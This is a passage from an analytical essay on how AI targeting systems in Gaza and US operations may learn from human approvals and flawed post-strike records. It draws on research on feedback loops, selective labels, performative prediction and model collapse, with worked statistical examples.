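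An approval is therefore usable as a label when the reviewer judged what the label records, such as whether the man is a member, and had evidence that the machine did not select. The force must also have recorded what he saw and measured how often reviewers in similar conditions let wrong cases through. Engineers can then weight the approval by the measured likelihood ratio. If nobody has measured the error rate, they should use a ratio of 1, which means they could keep the approval as a record of what the force did but should not treat it as evidence about the target. This would exclude approvals like those B. described. It would also exclude approvals made under the IDF's stated procedure until someone had measured their error rate, although they may well be much better. An analyst who records her judgment before seeing the machine's output cannot defer to it, though she could still make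 the same errors if she works from the same data.

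## What happens when a model is retrained on recommendations that humans approved?

In his 2023 lecture, Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 said that officers' feedback served "to enrich and improve our algorithm". If that feedback included approvals, and engineers trained the next version of the model on them, the unit had a label feedback loop, in which a model's output shapes the human judgments it is later retrained on. No public source shows that approvals became training labels in Israel or the United States, so the loop is possible but only partly supported by evidence.

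### Feedback and updates in Unit 8200

Accounts of the lecture differ on what Yoav's 150 updates were. The Jerusalem Post reports that they kept overloaded platforms running. Israel Defense reports that the unit was able to "update and upgrade the system about 150 times" during the 2021 operation, but does not explain what changed. An update could be a new data source, a repaired fault, a different threshold or a retrained model. Most of the updates were probably not retraining, because the unit produced about 200 new targets in the same operation, which would have given each of 150 rounds little more than one new target to learn from.

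In the same article, Yoav said the tool finds dangerous people from "a list of previously incriminated people". An analyst who approves a man the tool has found has arguably incriminated him, in the military's sense of the word, so he could be added to the list for the next search. Approvals would then influence the tool's later recommendations even if no engineer decided to use them as labels. It is not public whether names the tool found were added to its list.

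### Recommend, review, record, retrain

The model scores people and recommends those above the threshold. An analyst reviews each recommendation, a database records the decision, and engineers train the next model on the enlarged database. Suppose a model has learned to flag people who often phone ambulance stations. It recommends a nurse, a hurried analyst approves, and the database records her as a member. The next model has one more example linking such calls to membership, so it gives her colleagues higher scores.

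Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops into five types according to what the decision changes. One type affects which cases enter the training data, as when a hiring algorithm is trained only on data about the people a firm hired. Another changes the outcome before anyone records it. A targeting loop can combine the two, because the score determines whose file an analyst opens and may also influence the analyst's judgment. They found that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a model's biases, so a loop isn't necessarily harmful. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn of similar loops outside the military when people who label data for AI hand the work to other AI models or are influenced by them.

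### The cases nobody reviews

Even perfect reviewers would leave gaps in the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes selective labels as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

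In targeting, members who score below the threshold never reach an analyst, and a member whom an analyst wrongly clears may never come up for review again. Targeting labels are also weaker evidence than bail data, which record whether a released defendant appeared in court. An approval is only an opinion until something else, such as the aftermath of a strike, confirms or contradicts it.

With a cut-off of seven, the model in Christo's fictional town put 60 people on the list, 36 of them members, and missed 14 members. Suppose analysts judge all 60 correctly. An engineer who tests the model on the reviewed cases will find that it caught all 36 members, or 100%, when it actually caught 36 of 50, or 72%. If he then treats everyone without a label as a civilian, the next model will give people like the 14 missed members even lower scores.

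Doctors have long called this problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes, and cites a 2023 finding that testing a model only on patients with known results can badly distort estimates of its performance.

Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of review, a condition called overlap. A fixed threshold gives everyone below it no chance of review, so there are no reviewed cases from that group to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic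 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that if the decision-maker also saw something not in the records, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

Disagreement between reviewers over which cases to examine can help engineers estimate what was missed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses cases that some decision-makers would have examined and others would have passed over. Suppose one shift in Christo's town reviews everyone who scores at least five, another reviews only those who score at least seven, and residents are divided between the shifts at random. The first shift will find some of the nine members who score between five and seven, and engineers can use its results to estimate how many the second shift misses. The officer B. said that the army lowered its threshold on days without enough targets, which would have given analysts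 cases they normally never saw. But those extra reviews would have been useful only if analysts had spent long enough on them to tell members from civilians.

### How errors accumulate

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's errors depend on human review. The model starts with 1,000 seed labels, all "member", of which 5% are wrong. Each round adds 1,000 approved cases. The model repeats the errors in its labels and makes some of its own, so the error rate of its recommendations is always 5 percentage points higher than that of its labels.

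In the first round, 10% of the recommendations are wrong. If reviewers approve everything, they add 100 wrong labels to the original 50, so 150 of the 2,000 labels, or 7.5%, are wrong. The table extends this calculation to three rounds and includes reviewers like those in the earlier likelihood ratio example.

| Reviewers | Wrong labels at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
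|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 5% | 7.5% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| Check only that the target is male (95% of wrong cases pass) | 5% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Careful (30% of wrong and 95% of right cases pass) | 5% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Remove 90% of wrong cases and no right ones | 5% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Retraining on approved recommendations can therefore raise or lower the share of wrong labels in the data. With these inputs, reviewers who never reject a correct recommendation must catch just over half of the wrong ones to keep that share from rising in the first round. Without effective review, the share keeps rising, but more slowly, because each round is a smaller part of the total. After ten rounds, about 15% of the labels are wrong, and a test against the approvals would not reveal this.

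The increase comes entirely from the extra 5 points, which may be unrealistic. If the labellers' mistakes are random, a model can average them out and become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as counting rescue workers as operatives, are more likely to persist.

### How many human labels keep the loop in check?

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a procedure much like this one. It starts with examples that people labelled. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto tracked a bias, such as how often the model gives a particular answer, and compared it with the bias in the original human labels.

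Their result depends on how faithfully a model reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose the bias in its answers never differs from the bias in those data by more than δ, whatever the labels are, and that δ does not grow as the dataset does. Then, however many rounds follow,

total change in bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people and 5δ if a fifth do. In the earlier example, an office makes 50 independent decisions and reviews 1,000 recommendations a week. The limit there would be 21δ if the approvals merely repeated the model's answers. With no independent decisions, the formula gives no limit. The actual change can be much smaller than these limits.

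Their experiments produced both mild and severe feedback loops. In one, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, it labeled images "dog" only 0.8 percentage points more often, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had far more data. In another, the model labeled people's sex in pictures of activities such as cooking. Women made up about 70% of the people in the categories they tracked, but the first model labeled 90% of the people "female". After 16 rounds that share rose to 97%, and it reached 95% even when people supplied half of the new labels.

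The effect of retraining depends heavily on how a model labels people when it is unsure. Suppose 100 people look identical in the data and 60 of them are members. A model that always gives the more likely answer labels all 100 as members, so the next training set overstates membership among such people. A targeting threshold works similarly. A model that labelled a random 60 as members would preserve the proportion but would often be wrong about individuals. Commanders would not want names drawn at random, but engineers could store the 60% estimate as the label instead of "member".

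The limit is not guaranteed to hold in targeting. Taori and Hashimoto assume that humans and the model both label random samples from a population that stays the same, but in targeting, only the people the model flags receive labels.

### When the model decides where people look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a model that determines where its own data is collected. In its analysis, a police officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen by drawing a ball at random from an urn. The balls represent past crime records, with one colour for each district. If the officer finds a crime, he puts the ball back along with another of the same colour.

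If the districts have equal crime rates, the system never learns that they are equal. Each district's long-run share of visits is random, with probabilities that depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with 11%. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, crime rates would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the higher-crime district of two, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

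Both results have a counterpart in targeting. In an earlier example, six of the ten people on the force's list were in contact with commanders and four were typical junior fighters, although the commanders' circle contained only 20% of all members. In a large population with the same proportions, a force might divide its search between the two groups according to their shares of its list. If reviewers approve everyone, both groups produce approvals at the same rate, whether or not those approvals are correct. The share of the search that goes to the commanders' circle will then be random but centred on 60%, because that was the circle's share of the original list.

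Accurate reviewers would not bring it to 20% either. They would confirm 25% of the commanders' contacts and 80% of the people who resemble junior fighters, so the search would drift entirely towards the second group and stop finding members among the commanders' contacts. Better review removes false labels, but it doesn't make a force resume searching a group it has stopped searching.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each district's records in proportion to how often an officer visits it. Suppose he spends 900 of 1,000 days in one district and 100 in another, and finds a crime on 10% of days in both. He records 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's leaves nine from each, which reflects their equal crime rates. In their simulations, this correction brought both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial policing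 program, close to the right split, though PredPol's results remained noisy.

The correction assumes that an officer finds crimes at their true rate. A reviewer who approves almost everything breaks that assumption, and discarding some of his approvals at random won't make the rest more accurate. The correction also requires the officer to keep visiting both districts, because no correction can recover records from a district that nobody visits.

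### A loop can settle on the wrong answer

Engineers might be reassured if a model stopped changing from one round of retraining to the next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this happens for predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges him more interest, which makes default more likely.

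They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model again. Retraining converges to such a point if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. The other two quantities describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. γ is how sharply the loss curves around the best fit, and β is how abruptly its slope can change. Roughly, retraining settles if the model's influence on the data is weak enough, but may never settle if that influence is too strong. In one of their examples, every prediction brings about the opposite outcome, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

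A model can stop changing when it is retrained and still be wrong. Suppose analysts working alone would label 70% of people with a certain profile as members. When they see the model's score, they raise that share by a fifth of the amount by which the score exceeds 50%. The first model, trained on independent labels, gives these people a score of 70%. Analysts who see that score label 74% of them as members. The next model therefore gives a score of 74%, which raises the labeled share to 74.8%, and with further retraining both the score and the share settle at 75%. The score then matches the labels exactly, but both are 5 points too high. If analysts added half of the excess instead of a fifth, both would settle at 90%.

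Recent work finds that loops settle more readily than the 2020 condition suggests. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability under much weaker conditions for algorithms that keep adjusting as data arrive. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) divides each label into a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, and the model's influence. He proves that retraining moves towards the stable signal, if there is one, even when the model's influence is far stronger, provided engineers penalise large scores or rescale the scores each round. If an item's position accounted for 90% of its clicks on a website and its quality for 10%, the system would eventually rank items by quality.

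Hardt's theorem suggests that a force may avoid amplifying its early mistakes if its reviewers contribute even a little evidence. But the theorem guarantees only the ranking of cases, not the absolute numbers, and a force that sets a threshold needs to know what share of the people above it are members. The theorem also assumes that every kind of case stays in the data, which a fixed threshold prevents.

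Retraining can even get the ranking wrong if reviewers defer to the model more on some people than on others. Suppose the analysts' own evidence is worth 0.3 for one profile and 0.5 for another, but the model's score adds 60% of its value to the label for the first and 20% for the second. Without a penalty on large scores, the scores settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75 and 0.5/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625, so the profile with weaker evidence ranks higher. A strong penalty reduces this distortion. Uneven deference is realistic, since officers in Gaza reportedly gave junior targets much less scrutiny than senior ones.

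A stable signal can also be wrong. If every analyst counts rescue workers as operatives, with or without the model's advice, that error is part of the signal, and retraining will preserve it. If reviewers add nothing, there is no signal, and Hardt's idealised model does not change, so it keeps the errors of its seed labels. The labels in the table got worse because the model that produced them made new mistakes each round, whereas Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

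Independent labels can correct an early error, but slowly if the force keeps training on all its old data. Hardt derives the rate of correction for language models trained partly on their own text, and the same algebra applies to labels if the independent decisions and the approvals cover the same kinds of case. Suppose the initial dataset is as large as each later round, and 50 of every 1,050 new labels are independent and correct while the rest repeat the model's output. About 82% of the original error would remain after 100 rounds. If half of the new labels were independent and correct, about 11% would remain.

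### Telling the loop from the war

War also changes the data. Before an invasion, a man who moved house five times in a month might have been a fighter in hiding, whereas afterwards he may be a father looking for shelter. Phones change hands too. A model trained on the old patterns will make more mistakes even if nobody retrains it on approvals.

Retraining on new independent labels corrects this kind of drift. Retraining on approvals may make it worse, because a model that misclassifies displaced people as fighters will recommend them as targets, and reviewers who approve quickly will confirm the error. Perdomo and colleagues note that engineers routinely respond to a shift in the data by retraining, whatever its cause. Their theory does not account for the war, because it assumes the same model always produces the same data.

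Some changes come from both. If people swap phones because phones are used to target strikes, using the model has changed the features it relies on. Pagan and colleagues treat this feedback loop as separate from one that runs through the labels.

In a stable world, engineers could calculate the model's influence from three successive versions. In the earlier example, the scores were 70%, 74% and 74.8%, so they rose by 4 points and then by 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 4 gives one fifth, the degree to which analysts followed the model. From this, Hardt's method recovers the 70% they would have chosen alone. But suppose displacement raised the true share by one point just before the third version. That version's score would be 75.8%, the ratio would be 1.8/4, or 0.45, and the method would wrongly give 65% as the share analysts would have chosen alone. Hardt acknowledges that the calculation needs further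 assumptions when the world is also changing.

A more direct test is to compare analysts who have seen the model's output with analysts who haven't. If both groups start to label people with the same profile differently than before, the cause lies outside the feedback loop. If only the analysts who saw the output do, the model is probably influencing them.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) found few studies that follow such loops in practice, even on commercial websites, and no information on how often platforms retrain. They write that to trace cause and effect, researchers would need to know what the system recommended in each round, how people responded, and how those responses entered the next round of training. Yoav's remarks about feedback and updates include none of this information for Unit 8200.

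## Can what is learned after a strike correct the labels?

Independent labels can correct a model that has drifted. What investigators find at the site of a strike doesn't depend on the score that led to the attack, but most of what armed forces record after a strike concerns whether the weapon worked. There is also no laboratory test for whether a dead man belonged to an armed group, comparable to the biopsy a doctor can use to check a suspicious scan.

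### What a damage assessment records

Armed forces call their study of a strike's results a battle damage assessment. Under the US targeting doctrine of 2018, analysts estimate the physical damage, then whether the target can still function, and then how its loss affects the larger system it belonged to. They work from aircraft video, satellite images and intercepted communications. For a radar, the assessment can also test the label. If transmissions from the site stop, the target probably was a radar. For a person, analysts may learn only that he is dead, which doesn't show whether he was a fighter or a civilian.

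| Finding after the strike | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The crater is where planners aimed | The weapon hit | Whether it was the right place to hit |
| Relatives mourn the man by name | He is dead | Whether he was a member |
| Stored ammunition explodes | The building had a military use | Who lived there |
| A captured roster lists him | He was once a member | Whether he still was |

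In Gaza, the officers who spoke to Abraham said the army skipped this assessment for junior operatives marked by AI, to save time, but kept it for senior ones. The officers did not know whether the junior targets had died. Kingsley's investigation for The New York Times also found that the military routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. If these accounts are right, the army gave up a check that could have caught a common Lavender mistake, in which the target had passed his phone to a son or brother. An analyst who identified the dead in the house could have noticed that the target no longer had the phone.

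When intelligence staff follow up a strike, they may correct the casualty estimate but not the target label. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander named Biari. Common Dreams relays testimony to Haaretz that the military knew he was underground but not which building he was under, so it brought down all the buildings above his tunnel. It had forecast about 100 people killed or wounded. One veteran said that staff later put the deaths alone at around 250, relying partly on figures from Hamas. They had learned that the forecast was far too low, but not which building Biari had been under. If a database listed every collapsed building as a correctly identified target, a model like Habsora would learn from occupied buildings whose connection to Hamas was a tunnel that overhead cameras could not see.

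A force has no comparable record for the people it doesn't attack. Nobody opens a file to confirm that an analyst was right to clear a civilian. If the analyst clears a fighter by mistake, the force may find out only when the fighter appears in a battle or on a captured roster. Evidence from strikes can therefore reveal some false recommendations, but not how many members the model missed.

### The label after death

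Record-keepers have to classify each person killed, and the easiest classification to enter is the label that led to the strike. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) relays the same allegation as the Turkish state broadcaster, that the military recorded everyone flagged and killed as a "terrorist". Both outlets drew on Ben Daniel's article, and Anadolu cites no witness, document or number for the claim.

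Ben Daniel also writes that the military recorded the dead as "collateral damage", or NAZA, its Hebrew acronym. The two claims are compatible if the military recorded the flagged man as a "terrorist" and his relatives as NAZA. Ben Daniel adds that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of the roughly 70,000 dead as "terrorists". Taken literally, this would leave nobody to record as NAZA, so the remark is better evidence of how a senior officer spoke than of how staff filled in a database. The military would reject the allegation's premise, since it denied using any AI system that identifies operatives when it replied to the Lavender investigation (Fortune, 2024).

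The label that clerks enter by default for people whose status was never established can make a model look almost perfect. Suppose strikes kill 1,000 men whom a model flagged, 900 of them members and 100 civilians. Investigators pick 50 at random and correctly establish that 45 were members and five were civilians. If clerks record everyone else as "unknown", an engineer can estimate a precision of 90%, give or take about 8 percentage points. If they record everyone else as "terrorist", the database will hold 995 members and five civilians. The engineer would then calculate a precision of 99.5%, and the other 95 civilians would become training examples labelled as members.

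Reporters have described a similar default in American records. Citing several administration officials, Becker and Shane wrote in The New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2015, The Intercept published leaked slides on Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's anonymous source said the military labelled unidentified dead men "enemy killed in action" unless evidence showed otherwise. In 2016, the administration denied that it deemed every military-age man near a target a combatant. These reports concern official counts rather than training data, but an engineer looking for labelled examples might well start from such counts.

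A force can publish more specific claims about the people it kills. Shafaq News' *Israeli strikes killed two Hamas commanders* (2026) reports that the Israeli military named two men it had killed on 1 December and called one a cell commander and the other a deputy platoon commander. Outsiders can try to check a name and a rank, which they cannot do with a bare count of "terrorists". But the military chooses which deaths to announce, and it has little incentive to publicise a mistaken identification. Documents may not settle a person's status either. Shehada's *Debunking Israel's latest list of 'terrorist' journalists in Gaza* (2026) argues that the evidence against 170 media workers includes empty pages, clearly edited documents and snippets that nobody can verify.

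### A classified list of named fighters

The Israeli military apparently also kept a stricter record. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified intelligence database of 47,653 named Palestinians whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so these 8,900 made up roughly 17% of the total. Israeli officials had publicly claimed that as many as 20,000 militants were dead.

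The military did not dispute the database's existence when +972 and Local Call asked about it. It later told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect, without specifying which ones. The reporters' inference that the other 83% were civilians is also somewhat uncertain, because the list may have omitted some fighters and the ministry's count left out bodies still under the rubble. Even so, the gap between 8,900 and 20,000 is hard to explain unless the public claims included many people whom intelligence staff had not identified as fighters. One intelligence source told the reporters that people were "promoted" to terrorist after death. He said that, going by a brigade's figures, the army had killed twice as many Hamas operatives as there were in the area.

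Taking labels from the brigade's reports would thus produce a very different training set than taking them from the database. The database is the better source, but it mainly matches the dead to names already on a list. A match confirms that someone listed as a member has died, but it doesn't confirm that they were a member.

The list could still help to test Lavender. The reporters said it was apparently based on documents seized from the two groups, though they had not seen the documents. If that is right, analysts could check how many of the people Lavender marked also appear in those documents. A marked person who appears there was probably a member at some point. Someone missing from the documents might be a civilian, a recent recruit or a member of a unit whose papers nobody captured. The comparison would work for the living as well as the dead, so it wouldn't depend on a strike. The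 military has published no such comparison. It would be less useful if engineers had already trained Lavender on the same documents.

### The school in Minab

The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how a wrong target record can be discovered. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the strike to outdated data. According to the newspaper, officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring military base, but satellite images show a fence between the two by 2016. If the newspaper's account is right, the record was once correct but had been wrong for roughly a decade when the strike took place.

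A damage assessment alone could have recorded this strike as a success, because the missile hit the building whose coordinates officers had entered. The error became known because of who was inside. Iranian officials initially put the death toll at about 175, while Woodcock and Dorsey give a figure of at least 157. The building's label was wrong whichever figure is correct, but the difference would matter to engineers training a model to forecast civilian deaths.

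AI's part in the strike remains unproven. A person can copy an old entry into a target folder, and software can retrieve the same entry faster. In either case, a model trained on the agency's files could have learned from a school labelled as a military building. If analysts know the record's date and source, they can correct more than the school's label. They could search for other entries from the same source that nobody had checked for ten years, and might find many errors before anyone attacked the buildings.

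### Who finds the mistakes

Outsiders often find wrong labels before the military does. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The military had followed his car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing an attack. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Reporters from The New York Times spoke to Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues, examined security camera footage, and concluded that the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers. On 17 September, the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It had also cited a secondary explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car, so such signs are not proof that a label was right.

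That correction took less than three weeks, partly because reporters could reach the scene. Israel has kept foreign journalists from working independently in Gaza for most of the war. Airwars works remotely, gathering local news, social media posts and the names of the dead. Its researchers can often establish that a strike killed a family, but they may not be able to tell from a neighbour's post whether the father belonged to an armed group.

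Investigators who visit strike sites can find many more errors than official reviews do. Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 sites in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation published in 2017. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. Their sample covered only part of Iraq, and fighters could have left before Khan and Gopal arrived. But the gap is so large that a training set built from the coalition's acknowledged errors would probably have missed most of the real ones.

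Unlike outsiders, military investigators have access to the target folder, the video and the people who approved the strike. But they tend to ask whether anyone committed misconduct rather than whether the label was correct. They may clear an officer because his mistake was reasonable, even though the man he attacked was a civilian. If the file then closes with "no violation", an engineer could mistake this for confirmation of the label. According to Anadolu's summary, the Israeli military had examined only about 150 files by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes.

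In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to build up a specialist civilian-harm staff that would learn from past strikes as well as count casualties. In May 2026, three months after the bombing of Iran began, its inspector general reported that this work had lost staff and funding. A force that strikes faster with fewer investigators will probably confirm a smaller share of its errors, and the resulting shortage of corrections could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

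### From an investigation to a training set

By a rough calculation, investigations in Gaza may correct very few of the wrong labels. Ben Daniel writes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Even if all 150 files concerned separate strikes from those weeks, investigators would have examined 1% of them. Suppose that half of the files established who the target was, and that all 75 of these targets were civilians whom Lavender had wrongly marked. At the officers' error rate of one in ten, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, so the investigations would have corrected 2% of the errors. The actual share is probably much lower, since many files may concern buildings, senior commanders or soldiers' conduct.

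Someone would then have to find out which part of the process went wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes such systems as chains of algorithms, each feeding its output to the next. If a strike kills the wrong man, the cause may be a mistranslated call, a phone that changed hands, a bad score or an old address. Changing his label to "civilian" would be right in each case, but it would not fix a faulty translation tool. One former senior military official said in the NZ Herald reprint that the reports sent to Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or a machine. If so, investigators who relied on those reports could not trace an error to its origin.

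Investigated strikes are a biased sample, because investigators usually open a file after someone complains or many children die. If they examine 50 of these strikes and find that 40 hit civilians by mistake, this doesn't mean the model is wrong 80% of the time. The sample may also leave out a lone man whom the model wrongly flagged and whose family had no way to complain. Engineers can use the 40 strikes as training examples of serious mistakes, but to estimate precision they would also need investigators to examine strikes chosen at random.

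No public evidence shows that the Israeli or US military feeds post-strike findings into its targeting models. The available counts suggest that a force that did so would still have confirmed answers for only a few dozen or a few hundred people, compared with many thousands of approvals. Those answers would also arrive months or years later, when the force might already have changed its rules or retrained the model several times.

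## Does research on model collapse apply to targeting systems?

Findings from strikes can correct so few labels that approvals could eventually make up most of a force's training data. Researchers have studied a similar problem, called model collapse, in software that generates text and images. In model collapse, models lose accuracy and variety over generations as they learn from data that earlier models produced. A targeting model scores real people instead of generating fictional ones, so only some of this research applies to it.

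### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is the best-known study of model collapse. In it, a model trained on human data generates a new dataset, a second model learns from that dataset and generates another, and so on. The models first lose information about rare cases, which is called early collapse. By late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

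Errors enter in several ways. A finite dataset may, by chance, contain no example of a rare case. The model may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two separate clusters. Training may also miss the best fit, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Shumailov and colleagues consider sampling chance the main source of error, and it can cause collapse on its own.

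Suppose a database holds 100 people sorted by daily routine, and two of them are night-shift paramedics. The simplest possible model records the proportions exactly and generates 100 new people by drawing at random from them. The chance that none of the 100 is a paramedic is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If that happens, the next model, which is trained on those 100 people, will never generate a paramedic. After ten generations, the chance that paramedics have vanished is about 70%. A routine that half the people share will almost certainly still be there, but if the process runs long enough, only one routine will remain.

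Larger datasets slow this down. With 10,000 people, 200 of them paramedics, it would take roughly 600 generations for the paramedics to have a 50% chance of disappearing from the data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise conclude that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions with many samples. Sampling alone therefore mainly threatens routines that only a handful of people in the data follow.

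For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without any original data lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That could mean perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or rose by 20 to 28 points, but the first reading is hard to reconcile with the starting figure of 34. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

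By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Over the generations, the text became more predictable on average but also included more sequences that the original model would never have produced.

Part of the damage may come from how the software selected words. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Taori and Hashimoto compared the two methods in a similar loop, using the average number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing. Repetition isn't the whole explanation, because perplexity doubled when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases.

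### Whether it helps to keep the human data

The theory in the Nature paper assumes that each generation of models learns only from its predecessor's output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed only the notation for this assumption.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object that data usually accumulate, because old text stays online while people and machines add more. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the stories each round with new machine-written ones or adding the new ones to the old. Replacing the stories made the models' error grow, while adding to them kept it level or reduced it. Even the original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here means only the data used to train the first model.

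Their mathematical model is closer to targeting, because the inputs stay the same and only the labels are machine-made. In each round, the current model labels the inputs, with some random noise added, and the next model learns from those labels. If engineers keep only the newest labels, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times that of the first model. If they keep the labels from every round, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds 1.65. If they discard old labels but generate a larger set each round, the multiple is roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows slowly but without limit.

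| Round | Keep only the newest labels | Keep only the newest, but generate more each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In an experiment with pictures of faces, error rose even when researchers kept all the data, though much more slowly than when they replaced old data with new. The models still generated both men and women but no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

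*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also finds that models collapse when each generation sees only synthetic data, and that real data prevent this only if the synthetic share is not too large. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a bleaker result. They mix real examples with machine-made ones that have the same kinds of input but follow a slightly wrong labelling rule. For a simple linear model with plenty of data,

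error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

The first term depends on random noise σ², the number of features *d* and the number of examples *n*, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second depends on the machine-made share *p* and on *c*², the average squared gap between the wrong rule and the right one, so adding data does not reduce it.

Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But in this formula, a 1% share leaves a lasting error of only 0.01% of *c*², which few users would notice. The error rises to 1% of *c*² at a 10% share and 25% at a 50% share. In the earlier example of an office making 50 independent decisions and 1,000 approvals a week, the machine-made share would be about 95% if the approvals merely repeated the model's answers, and the lasting error would be 91% of *c*². A small share of machine labels is therefore much less concerning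 than a share that grows as analysts stop working alone.

Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues partly support the theory. Networks that recognize handwritten digits stopped improving as the synthetic share rose. GPT-2 language models improved more slowly, and the researchers expect, but did not show, that these models would eventually stop improving. Giving machine labels less weight did not solve the problem, because with plentiful real data the best weight for those labels approached zero.

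Both groups can be right because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as error that stops falling. Gerstgrasser's group also studies random noise, which averages out, whereas Dohmatob's group studies a consistently wrong rule, which does not.

The debate has since moved towards how to combine the two kinds of data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that mixing them causes strong collapse under stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method usually used to train large models. It also proves that a two-stage procedure avoids the problem in the same simple setting. A force could presumably use such a procedure only if it knew which labels came from people.

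### What a checker can prevent

A person or a better model can check machine-made data before anyone trains on them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study real inputs with machine-made labels and a checker who keeps or discards each example. They calculate a breakdown point, the highest error rate in the machine's labels from which the next model can still recover:

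breakdown point = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

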